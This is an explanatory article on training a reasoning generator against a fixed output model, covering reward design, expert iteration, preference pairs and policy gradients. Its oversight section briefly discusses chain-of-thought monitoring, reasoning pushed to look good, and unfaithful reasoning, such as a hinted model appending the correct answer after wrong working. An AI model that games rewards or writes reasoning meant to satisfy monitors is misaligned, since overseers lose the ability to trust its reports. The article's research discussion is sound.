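# Training a reasoning generator against a fixed output model: how reward reaches the reasoning

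## What does it mean to train only the model that writes the reasoning?

Training a reasoning generator against a fixed output model is a way to improve the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes. One model, the generator, reads a question and writes reasoning. A second model, the output model, reads that reasoning and gives the answer. Training then uses a score for the answer to update the generator and leaves the output model unchanged. So any improvement in the answers during training has to come from the generator's reasoning.

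A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and its randomness means the same question can produce different passages. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny as the passage gets longer, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is zero for a passage that is certain and more negative for less likely ones.

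The probabilities depend on the network's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these weights by training on a very large body of text, then adjust them for a narrower purpose, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a collection of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often works better than supervised fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning.

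A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. Prompting a model to "show its work" can improve the answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes this in less anthropomorphic terms than "thinking", as the network running a longer computation whose length depends on how much it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the extra text matters in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information inside the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Only the written tokens can carry it back to the earlier layers, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory.

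### From question to reward

One round of training goes like this:

1. A training set supplies a question $x$, often with a reference answer $y^*$, the answer known to be correct.
2. The generator $G$ reads $x$ and samples a chain of thought $z$. Each such draw is a reasoning sample.
3. The output model $F$ reads $z$, usually together with $x$, and produces an answer $y$.
4. A scoring rule turns the result into a number, the reward $R$.
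5. A training algorithm changes the weights of $G$ so that reasoning which led to high rewards becomes more probable. The weights of $F$ do not move.

In symbols, with an outcome score as the reward, training tries to raise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G_\theta(z\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim F(y\mid x,z)}\,[R(y,y^*)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. The formula averages over questions, then over the reasoning that $G$ writes for each question, then over the answers that $F$ gives after reading it. On the right-hand side $\theta$ appears only once, attached to $G$.

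The reward scores only the output $y$, but the update changes how $G$ writes the reasoning $z$. The reasoning affects the reward only through the output model, which stays fixed during training.

### The price of 18 pens

Suppose three pens cost £2 and the question is how much 18 pens cost. Eighteen pens make six lots of three, so the answer is £12. Suppose also that $G$ only ever writes one of four pieces of reasoning. All the numbers below are invented.

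| Sample | What $G$ writes | How often $G$ writes it | Chance that $F$ then answers £12 | Log-probability of £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full, correct working | 30% | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| B | The right method with a slip | 40% | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| C | The bare correct answer | 5% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| D | Irrelevant text | 25% | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| No reasoning | Nothing; $F$ sees only the question | n/a | 0.20 | −1.61 |

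The average chance of success with reasoning is

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5025.

Reasoning therefore raises $F$'s success rate from one in five to about one in two, even though a quarter of the samples (the irrelevant ones) make $F$ less likely to succeed than it would be with no reasoning. Sample C helps most, and it contains no working.

Training $G$ can change how often each sample appears but not how $F$ responds to it, so the 0.90 after correct working and the 0.40 after a slip stay the same. A generator confined to these four samples could therefore raise the average to at most 0.95, and only by writing the bare answer every time. A generator that always wrote correct working would reach 0.90.

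### What the reward measures

The simplest choice is an outcome reward, which is 1 if $F$ answers £12 and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute but noisy. For example, the same reasoning in Sample B earns 1 on two tries in five and 0 on the rest.

To compute a likelihood reward, the trainer feeds $F$ the reasoning followed by the reference answer, £12, and uses the probability that $F$ gives to £12 as the reward. The trainer doesn't sample an answer, so sample B earns 0.40 every time. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) points out that this probability equals the average of the 0-or-1 reward when only an exact match counts as correct. The two rewards therefore train the generator in the same direction on average, but the likelihood reward is less noisy. It requires access to the output model's probabilities, so if a service returns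 only finished text, the trainer has to compute rewards from that text.

Going from irrelevant text to a flawed method raises the probability of £12 by 0.30, and going from there to correct working raises it by 0.50. The corresponding gains in log-probability are 1.39 and 0.81, so a log-probability reward puts more weight on improving very poor reasoning. The logarithm matters even more for long answers. If $F$ gave each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small to be a useful reward, while the log-probability would be a usable −105.

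Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these options on two sets of maths problems with checkable answers and two sets of long-form answers, using Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. Only the log-probability reward performed well on all four sets; raw probability worked on short answers but did not improve results on long ones. On the long-form sets, however, the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning without any chain of thought, and the reasoning shrank early in training and stayed very short. The same model also wrote both the reasoning and the answer in these experiments, so the ranking may not carry over to a fixed $F$.

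Another variant measures improvement over no reasoning. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a generator to plan the next chapter of a novel, using the real next chapter as the reference. Their measure is perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric average), so lower is better. The improvement is

$$I=\left[1-\frac{\text{perplexity of the chapter with the plan}}{\text{perplexity of the chapter without it}}\right]\times 100.$$

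If "£12" were a single token, its perplexity would be 1/0.20 = 5 without reasoning and 1/0.90 = 1.11 after correct working, an improvement of 78%. Irrelevant text that doubled the perplexity would score −100%. Reasoning changes the perplexity of a chapter far less than that of a sum's answer. Gurung and Lapata therefore gave half the maximum reward for an improvement of 0.05% and the full reward from 2% upward. Before training, the plans made the real chapter slightly less likely on average.

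When a task has no single right answer, the reward can be a rating of $F$'s output. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used several kinds of score to train small models that write advice for larger ones. For tax calculations, the reward was 0 or 1. For translation, it measured how closely the output's wording matched a reference translation, which gives partial credit. For a review-writing task, each user had a preference that the prompt never stated, and the advisor had to learn it from the scores alone.

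Trainers often subtract something from the reward as well. A KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure) charges the generator for drifting away from its starting point $G_0$. For a single reasoning sample the charge is

$$\beta\,\log\frac{G_\theta(z\mid x)}{G_0(z\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose training pushed the bare answer from 5% of samples to 50%. The log-ratio for that sample would be ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 each bare answer would lose 0.23 of its reward. The purpose is to keep the generator writing roughly the kind of prose it wrote before. Not everyone finds the penalty worth having: *Logic-RL* (2025), a study of a model trained on a small set of logic puzzles, reports that removing it sometimes helped, especially when the starting model was already strong.

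### What the output model reads, and which model it is

If $F$ sees the question as well as the reasoning, it can fall back on its own abilities, which in the pens example are worth 0.20. If it sees only the reasoning, the reasoning must contain everything it needs. "Six lots at £2 is £12" would be enough, but "Divide by the pack size and multiply by the price" would not, because $F$ would have neither number.

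In *Markovian Agents for Truthful Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) measured how hiding the question affects accuracy. Averaged over five sets of questions, accuracy was 66.6% when the answer had to come from the reasoning alone and 70.2% when the question stayed visible. The gap was widest on a broad test of academic knowledge (55.5% against 68.7%) and vanished on long additions. Their design is close to the fixed-$F$ one, but their answering model shares its weights with the generator and learns along with it, so these figures are only a rough guide. Hiding the question also doesn't rule out sample C, since "£12" is enough for $F$ to produce the answer. Viteri and colleagues recognise this problem and assume in their argument that the text to be predicted is much longer than the reasoning, because otherwise the generator could just pass the answer along.

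Some setups show $F$ only part of what the generator writes. In the story experiment, $F$ saw the background to the novel and the finished plan, but not the reasoning that led to the plan. That reasoning could affect the reward only by shaping the plan.

The output model can be a different model, as when Asawa and colleagues paired small Qwen advisors with GPT and Gemini models, or a copy of the generator frozen at the start of training. Gurung and Lapata chose the copy because a KL penalty already needs the starting model in memory, so using it as $F$ too adds very little computation. If trainers keep updating the copy, it is no longer a fixed $F$. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, NOVER, in which a "synchronized" proxy model scores the reference answer.

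### How ordinary reasoning models differ

In most reasoning models, one set of weights writes the chain of thought and then the answer. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) observes that there is typically no formal boundary between the two. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a single model trained with reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with known answers.

A reward for the answer then changes both halves of the system. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write the update for the log-probability reward as a sum of two terms. The first makes helpful reasoning more likely. The second directly raises the probability of the reference answer given whatever reasoning came before it, and this term disappears when $F$ is fixed.

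In the pens example, a single model could learn to say £12 even after a mistake in the working or after irrelevant text, and its score would rise with no improvement in the reasoning. Keeping $F$ fixed prevents this, but it also means $F$ cannot learn to make better use of good reasoning. If $F$ gives the wrong answer after one correct working in ten at the start of training, it will still do so at the end.

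### Reasons for leaving the output model alone

Developers often train only the reasoning generator because they cannot train the output model. The companies behind GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, for example, sell access to the models but keep the weights, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them in the usual way. Even when the weights are open, training a small generator takes much less compute than training a large output model. *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built for this reason. Freezing the output model also preserves its other skills, which further training can damage.

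Running $F$ costs money even when it isn't being trained. Asawa and colleagues calculated that 200 training examples, with 20 passes over them and eight samples per example, would take 32,000 calls to the output model, which would cost thousands of dollars with the strongest models. They trained against cheaper models instead and used the expensive ones afterwards.

Another motive is to make the answer depend on the reasoning. Earlier research had found that some models give the same answer even after an experimenter alters their chain of thought, which suggests that their answers didn't fully depend on it. Viteri and colleagues built their system in response, and freezing $F$ serves the same aim, because a gain in accuracy then can't come from $F$ learning the answers. Such a gain shows that the text is useful to $F$, but not that it records how the generator reached its conclusion. Viteri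 and colleagues concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and compose suitable reasoning afterwards.

The last motive is oversight, though the case for it is weaker. A monitor, human or automated, can read a chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that when the same weights write the reasoning and the output, training the output to look good may also push the reasoning towards looking good. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed using separate models for the reasoning and the output. Training only $G$ is an odd way to do this, because $F$ cannot learn to make the output more attractive, so all the pressure for an attractive output acts on the reasoning.

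Separate weights leave another problem unsolved. As *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) puts it, training shapes the reasoning to produce a rewarded output. A monitor later uses the same text to predict how that output behaves, but the usual objectives don't necessarily preserve details that matter only to the monitor. Two versions of the working for the pens problem receive the same average reward if they make $F$ equally likely to output £12, even if a reader could check the arithmetic in only one.

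## What does fine-tuning on selected reasoning samples do?

The simplest way to turn the score into a change in the generator is to throw out the reasoning that led to wrong answers and fine-tune on what is left. Repeating this over several rounds is called expert iteration. Each round goes like this:

1. For every question $x$, the generator $G$ writes $N$ reasoning samples.
2. The output model $F$ reads each sample and gives an answer.
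3. The trainer keeps the samples whose answer matches the reference answer $y^*$.
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches $G$ to write the kept reasoning when it sees the question.
5. The new $G$ writes the samples for the next round.

The loop needs only $F$'s finished answers, not its probabilities.

### One round on the pens problem

A piece of reasoning enters the training set if $G$ writes it and $F$ then answers correctly. The chance of both is $G(z\mid x)$ times $F(y^*\mid x,z)$, and dividing by the total gives that reasoning's share of the kept samples. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the fine-tuned generator reproduces those shares:

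$$G_{\text{new}}(z\mid x)=\frac{G(z\mid x)\,F(y^*\mid x,z)}{\sum_{z'}G(z'\mid x)\,F(y^*\mid x,z')}$$

For the price of 18 pens, the numbers are:

| Sample | Share before | Chance that $F$ answers £12 | Kept, per 100 drawn | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full, correct working | 30% | 0.90 | 27.0 | 53.7% |
| B: right method with a slip | 40% | 0.40 | 16.0 | 31.8% |
| C: the bare answer | 5% | 0.95 | 4.75 | 9.5% |
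| D: irrelevant text | 25% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0% |

$F$'s average success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Irrelevant text drops from 25% of the samples to 5%. The procedure does not penalise it directly, but the other samples fill more of the kept set. The bare answer nearly doubles its share, and further rounds would keep favouring it because its success rate, 0.95, is the highest in the column.

The rise of 0.20 equals the variance of $F$'s success chance across the samples (0.102) divided by its mean (0.5025), and the same formula holds for any set of samples. So selection works when some reasoning helps $F$ much more than other reasoning. If every sample helped equally, a round would change nothing, however many samples the trainer drew.

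### Reasoning as a hidden variable

The formula for $G_{\text{new}}$ is Bayes' rule. The training set records questions and answers but not the reasoning between them, so the reasoning is a hidden variable. The prior is the probability of each piece of reasoning under $G$, before the answer is taken into account, and the likelihood is the probability of the answer under $F$ given that reasoning. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior, which is the distribution of reasoning given that the answer was £12.

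Statisticians have a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, called expectation-maximisation. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, use it to derive expert iteration for a single model, and their argument carries over to a fixed $F$. Write $p(y^*\mid x)$ for the overall chance of the right answer, which is 0.5025 in the pens example before training. For any distribution $q$ over reasoning,

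$$\log p(y^*\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log F(y^*\mid x,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,G_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where KL measures how far $q$ is from the generator's distribution and equals zero when they match. The expectation step picks the $q$ that makes the two sides equal, which is the posterior. The maximisation step then holds $q$ still and adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$. Because $F$ is fixed, $\theta$ appears only in the KL term, so the best $G$ can do is copy $q$, and fine-tuning on the kept samples is a way of copying it. The right-hand side can only go up in this step, so a perfectly fitted round never lowers the chance of the right answer.

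A trainer who can see $F$'s probabilities can also keep every sample and weight it by $F(y^*\mid x,z)$, instead of choosing which samples to discard. This aims at the same posterior with less noise, because correct reasoning is no longer discarded the one time in ten that $F$ gets the answer wrong. The weights can't be negative, however, so the trainer can't use the log-probability reward directly as a weight.

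Long reference answers cause trouble here too. If one sample makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 0.5% more probable than another sample does, its weight is about 147 times larger, and the generator in effect trains on one sample per question.

### What the filter loses and what it lets through

In the pens example, about half of the samples fail, and the generator learns nothing from them. Fine-tuning never penalizes the mistake of dividing 18 by three and getting five; it only trains the generator on other samples.

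The loss is worse for hard questions. If $G$ and $F$ together succeed 2% of the time, the chance that eight samples all fail is $0.98^8$, or 85%, in which case the question adds no training data that round. Even with many more samples, the question has little influence, because a question with a 90% success rate contributes 45 times as many kept samples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard for the starting model. Those 34 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, and five problems had no correct sample.

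Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trace this neglect to the objective. Training on all the successes pooled together raises the average probability of a right answer, and the gradient of that average (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) weights each question by its current success rate. Averaging the log-probability instead removes that factor, so a question with a 2% success rate gets the same weight as one with 90%. A trainer can approximate this by keeping the same number of successful samples for each question that has any.

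The filter also keeps reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. In the pens example, 37% of the kept samples contain a slip or nothing relevant. This is more likely when a separate output model can see the question and solve the problem itself. It is also more likely on multiple-choice tests, because a guess among five options is right one time in five, whereas a number is much harder to guess. Phan and colleagues found right answers with wrong reasons much less often on numerical problems than on a mixed set with many multiple-choice tasks.

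*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified model, lucky successes die out over repeated rounds. For example, suppose a chain has two steps with two options at each, and the generator picks the right option 60% of the time. It gets both steps right 36% of the time, and another 16% of the time it gets both wrong but the errors cancel to give a correct answer. Of the kept chains, 16/52 or 31% are therefore flawed. After fine-tuning on them, the generator gets each step right 69% of the time, and the flawed share falls to 16% in the next round and 4% in the one after. If the generator starts at 50% on both steps, sound and flawed chains are equally common and fine-tuning doesn't improve the generator.

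This result depends heavily on the assumption that the generator produces each step from only the step before it. The generator must then learn general patterns for each step, and the more common pattern prevails. A generator that takes the question and all its earlier steps as input, as real ones do, could reproduce the flawed chains in full. Because both kinds of chain always earn a reward of 1, the ratio of 36 to 16 would then never change. Chang and colleagues found that flawed chains became rarer when they trained small language models, but they had restricted those models to reading one step at a time.

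### STaR, ReST-EM and TRICE

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the method to language-model reasoning in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They took the idea from an older technique in which a fast "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert"; in STaR, a check against the correct answer replaces the expert. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, about ten worked examples, and it wrote one piece of reasoning per question by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. To limit overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

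The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new questions. For each question the model had failed, they then added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the model reached the answer, they added the reasoning to the training set without the hint, as though the model had come up with it unaided. In terms of Bayes' rule, the hint gives a more direct way to sample from the posterior, the distribution of reasoning given the correct answer, because the model sees the answer while it reasons instead of having to reach it by chance.

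On a multiple-choice test of common sense, STaR scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, hints raised STaR's score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 5.8%.

Later papers reported problems with hints. Singh and colleagues found in early tests that hints led to many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Phan and colleagues tried using hints to get training started on GSM8K, but learning was slower and the results were worse. In a related experiment, they trained a second model to write reasoning with the answer in view. It learned to reason as if it had no hint and then insert the right answer at the end. In one case, its reasoning arrived at a loss of $10,000, but its final line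 gave 70,000. With a separate $F$, a hinted generator can take an even easier route by stating the answer for $F$ to copy.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, drops the hints and samples much more. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and drew 32 solutions for each competition maths problem and 64 for each coding problem. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. Each round of training again started from the base model. Repeated rounds helped in maths, where three rounds reached 41.9% and a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In coding, which had about a third as many training problems, performance on new problems fell in the second round, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. Training on one of the model's own correct solutions per question also beat training on one human-written solution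 for the same questions.

STaR avoided random sampling because Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that on arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. ReST-EM sampled at random and still did well. Phan and colleagues, who also sampled at random, suggest that stronger starting models may explain the difference, since their reasoning is more often sound to begin with.

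TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, addresses the disappearing questions by keeping each question in the training set once the model has solved it. It stores one piece of reasoning per question. At each training step the model writes a new one, which replaces the stored one if it gives the right answer. Otherwise, training reuses the stored one. By the end, TRICE had valid reasoning for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, against 80.2% for STaR.

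TRICE also learns from failures. When a new sample is wrong, the update makes it less probable, and this effect gets stronger as the model's overall accuracy rises, because a failure gives much more information about what to avoid when the model usually succeeds than when it usually fails. Learning from failures raised average accuracy on 27 varied reasoning tasks from 67.8% to 72.8%. On the same tasks, STaR got 62.0%, and plain rejection sampling, which draws several samples and trains on the correct ones, got 64.6%.

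Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE beats rejection sampling on both test sets, but on GSM8K they report 77.9% for rejection sampling and 74.7% for TRICE. So TRICE did better on small, varied tasks with around 150 training examples each, while rejection sampling with a few samples per question did better on GSM8K, which had thousands of training examples.

STaR, ReST-EM and TRICE don't use a fixed output model. STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune one model on the reasoning and answer together, so some of their gains may come from better answering. TRICE keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a "soft prompt", a set of adjustable numbers placed before the question, but that prompt affects the answer as well as the reasoning.

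An appendix by Phan and colleagues comes closest to the design with a separate $F$. It covers answers that depend on the reasoning only loosely, such as a summary written from an outline. New reasoning then replaces the old with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{F(y^*\mid x,z_{\text{new}})}{F(y^*\mid x,z_{\text{old}})}\right\}.$$

If the memory holds working for the pens problem that contains a slip (0.40) and the generator writes correct working (0.90), the correct working always replaces it. In the reverse case, the swap happens 44% of the time. Over many steps the remembered sample follows the posterior, without any need to sample an answer from $F$. Phan and colleagues give no results for this version.

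Chang and colleagues name seven of STaR's many successors, including V-STaR, which also uses the incorrect solutions, to train a separate model that judges answers. STaR is still used as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026), for instance, compares against it and notes that it often raises accuracy while making calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, much worse.

### Best-of-N and preference pairs

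A trainer with a graded score can rank the samples by reward and fine-tune on only the top one for each question. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) this way. With a 0-or-1 reward, the top samples are the correct ones. With the likelihood reward, this method selects much more strongly than ordinary filtering. Taking the best of four on the pens problem gives a training set with 63.6% correct working, 17.5% working with a slip, 18.5% bare answers and 0.4% irrelevant text. After one round, $F$'s average success would be 0.82, compared with 0.71 from keeping every success.

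Best-of-N also keeps hard questions in the training set, because it selects a sample for every question. If all the samples for a question are bad, fine-tuning still trains the generator on the best of them.

Preference pairs make use of the rejects. The trainer matches a kept sample $z^+$ with a rejected sample $z^-$ for the same question and trains $G$ to favour the first. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

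$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{G_\theta(z^+\mid x)}{G_0(z^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{G_\theta(z^-\mid x)}{G_0(z^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $G_0$ is the starting generator, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when $G$ makes the kept sample more probable, relative to $G_0$, than the rejected one. Training requires at least one success and one failure for each question, so $G$ still learns nothing from a question where every sample fails.

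A separate $F$ adds noise to the labels. In some pairs, one sample has correct working and the other has a slip, and only one of them succeeded. The sample with the slip succeeded in 7% of these pairs, because $F$ happened to recover from the slip and fail on the correct working. Choosing pairs by likelihood instead of by a single sampled answer avoids this.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

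Fine-tuning on selected samples is a simple form of reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT as a special case of Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In practice, the methods differ in how they treat failures and how often they draw new samples.

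Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that these differences mattered less than most people had assumed. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model, drawing four samples per question from the current model in every round. The untrained model's average accuracy over three sets of maths problems was 23.6%. RAFT raised it to 52.3%, and a version of RAFT that limits how far each update can go raised it to 56.1%. GRPO, a widely used method that compares each sample with the average for its question and so learns from failures too, reached 56.3%. Iterated DPO reached 48.8%.

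RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs then became less varied, so it had fewer new solutions to find and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that questions where every sample fails can do real harm in plain Reinforce. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to ignoring these questions, so dropping them has benefits as well as drawbacks.

Chaudhry got a much weaker result for selection. Chaudhry gave both methods the same counting problems and the same checker, and tuned only the selection method. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on new problems. After one round of selection, the model scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, hardly different from the untrained model's 67.3%. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0%, selection at best 29.7%, and GRPO up to 58.0%.

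The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Chaudhry's main selection runs drew all their samples once, from the untrained model, while RAFT in the other study drew new ones every round. In Chaudhry's study, three rounds of selection with new samples recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. GRPO had drawn new samples 300 times, so more rounds of selection might recover more. These results also come from one artificial task and one 4-billion-weight model. Still, a single round of selection seems unlikely to work well for hard questions, and frequent resampling looks like the better choice for a trainer who uses this method.

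In both studies the same model wrote the reasoning and the answer. Viteri and colleagues compared expert iteration with policy gradients in a design closer to a fixed $F$; their results are in the next section. With a separate output model, resampling takes more compute because each new piece of reasoning requires another call to $F$.

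## How does a policy gradient carry reward past the fixed model?

A policy gradient uses every reasoning sample, including those a filter would discard. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever makes the choices, here the generator $G$. Each update makes a sample more probable if its reward was above average and less probable if it was below, and the change is larger the further the reward is from the average.

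### Where backpropagation stops

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. This method works backwards from a score through the calculations that produced it, and finds how much a tiny change in each weight would change the score. It requires every calculation to be smooth, so that a tiny change in the input makes a tiny change in the output.

Sampled text changes in jumps as the weights change. Suppose $G$ gives the next word a 60% chance of being "six" and a 40% chance of being "five". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "six" if the number is below 0.60. If a small change in the weights raises the chance of "six" to 60.1%, the word stays the same for 999 random numbers in 1,000, so $F$ receives the same reasoning and the score doesn't change. For the remaining one, the word changes from "five" to "six" and the score jumps. The slope at this step is therefore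 zero almost everywhere, however good or bad the reasoning was.

Even with access to $F$'s weights, a trainer can backpropagate from the answer through $F$ only as far as the words that $F$ read. This shows which words affected the answer, but the gradient can't reach $G$'s weights because $G$ produced those words by random sampling.

### The gradient of the average reward

The average reward over all possible reasoning does change smoothly. In the pens example, moving one percentage point of probability from irrelevant text to correct working raises $F$'s success rate by 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.008. For any single question $x$,

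$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z \nabla_\theta G_\theta(z\mid x)\sum_y F(y\mid x,z)\,R(y,y^*)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. $F$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it only multiplies the gradient and has none of its own. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different texts of 100 tokens. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so $\nabla_\theta G=G\,\nabla_\theta\log G$. Substituting this gives

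$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim F}\big[R(y,y^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(z\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over things the system can sample. The trainer draws reasoning $z$ from $G$, gets an answer from $F$ and scores it. It then backpropagates through $G$ alone, with the text held fixed, to find the change in $G$'s parameters that would make $z$ more probable, and multiplies that change by $R$. This is Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guess-and-check, in which the model guesses, a reward function evaluates the guesses, and training uses the usual next-token loss with each guess weighted by its reward. Every token in a guess gets the same weight, whether it helped or not.

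$F$ affects the update only through the number $R$, so it doesn't have to be a neural network. With an outcome reward, the trainer needs only finished answers from $F$, and a closed model behind a paid interface works as well as an open one. This let Asawa and colleagues train small advisors for GPT and Gemini models.

Suppose $G$ has one adjustable score for each of the four pieces of reasoning in the pens example, and the probability of each piece is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for each score is the piece's probability times its advantage. The advantage is the piece's average reward minus the overall average of 0.5025.

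| Sample | Share before | Average reward | Advantage | Share × advantage | Share after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full, correct working | 30% | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.119 | 33.8% |
| B: right method with a slip | 40% | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.041 | 38.4% |
| C: the bare answer | 5% | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.022 | 5.1% |
| D: irrelevant text | 25% | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.101 | 22.6% |

This step raises $F$'s success rate from 0.50 to 0.53, and a training run has many such steps. The bare answer has the highest advantage, but the score for correct working rises about five times as much because $G$ writes correct working six times as often. So early in training, a policy gradient mostly reinforces good reasoning that $G$ already writes fairly often.

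### Baselines and GRPO

The average reward in this example serves as a baseline. Subtracting a baseline $b$ doesn't change the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible reasoning always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_z G_\theta(z\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy. With raw 0-or-1 rewards, a failure produces no update, and a success makes the sampled reasoning more probable even if it was irrelevant text after which $F$ answers correctly only one time in ten. Averaging over many samples corrects this, but slowly. In the four-score example, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the four scores, is 0.33 with raw rewards and 0.14 with the baseline. It drops to 0.05 if the trainer also replaces the sampled answer with $F$'s probability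 of £12. Raw rewards would need about six times as many samples to match that precision.

The same calculation helps decide how to use calls to $F$. Sampling a second answer from $F$ for the same reasoning lowers the variance from 0.14 to 0.10. Using that call on a new piece of reasoning instead lowers it to 0.07, so new reasoning is usually the better choice when a call to $F$ takes more compute than a sample from $G$.

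A trainer doesn't know the average reward in advance. One solution is to train another network, called a critic, to predict it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced with the DeepSeekMath model in 2024, removes the critic. The generator writes a group of samples for the same question, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the advantage of sample $i$ as

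$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If four of eight samples succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one of eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the trainer skips the question. A close relative, RLOO, compares each sample with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by $\sigma$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the two together as policy-gradient training without a learned critic.

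Training often takes several gradient steps on one batch of samples, so by the later steps the generator no longer matches the one that produced them. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping then removes any gain in the training objective from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

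Dividing by $\sigma$ also changes how much each question counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight that different methods give to a question with success rate $p$. Maximising expected reward gives every question a weight of 1, GRPO gives it $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and maximising the logarithm of the success rate gives it $1/p$.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Log of success rate |
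|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

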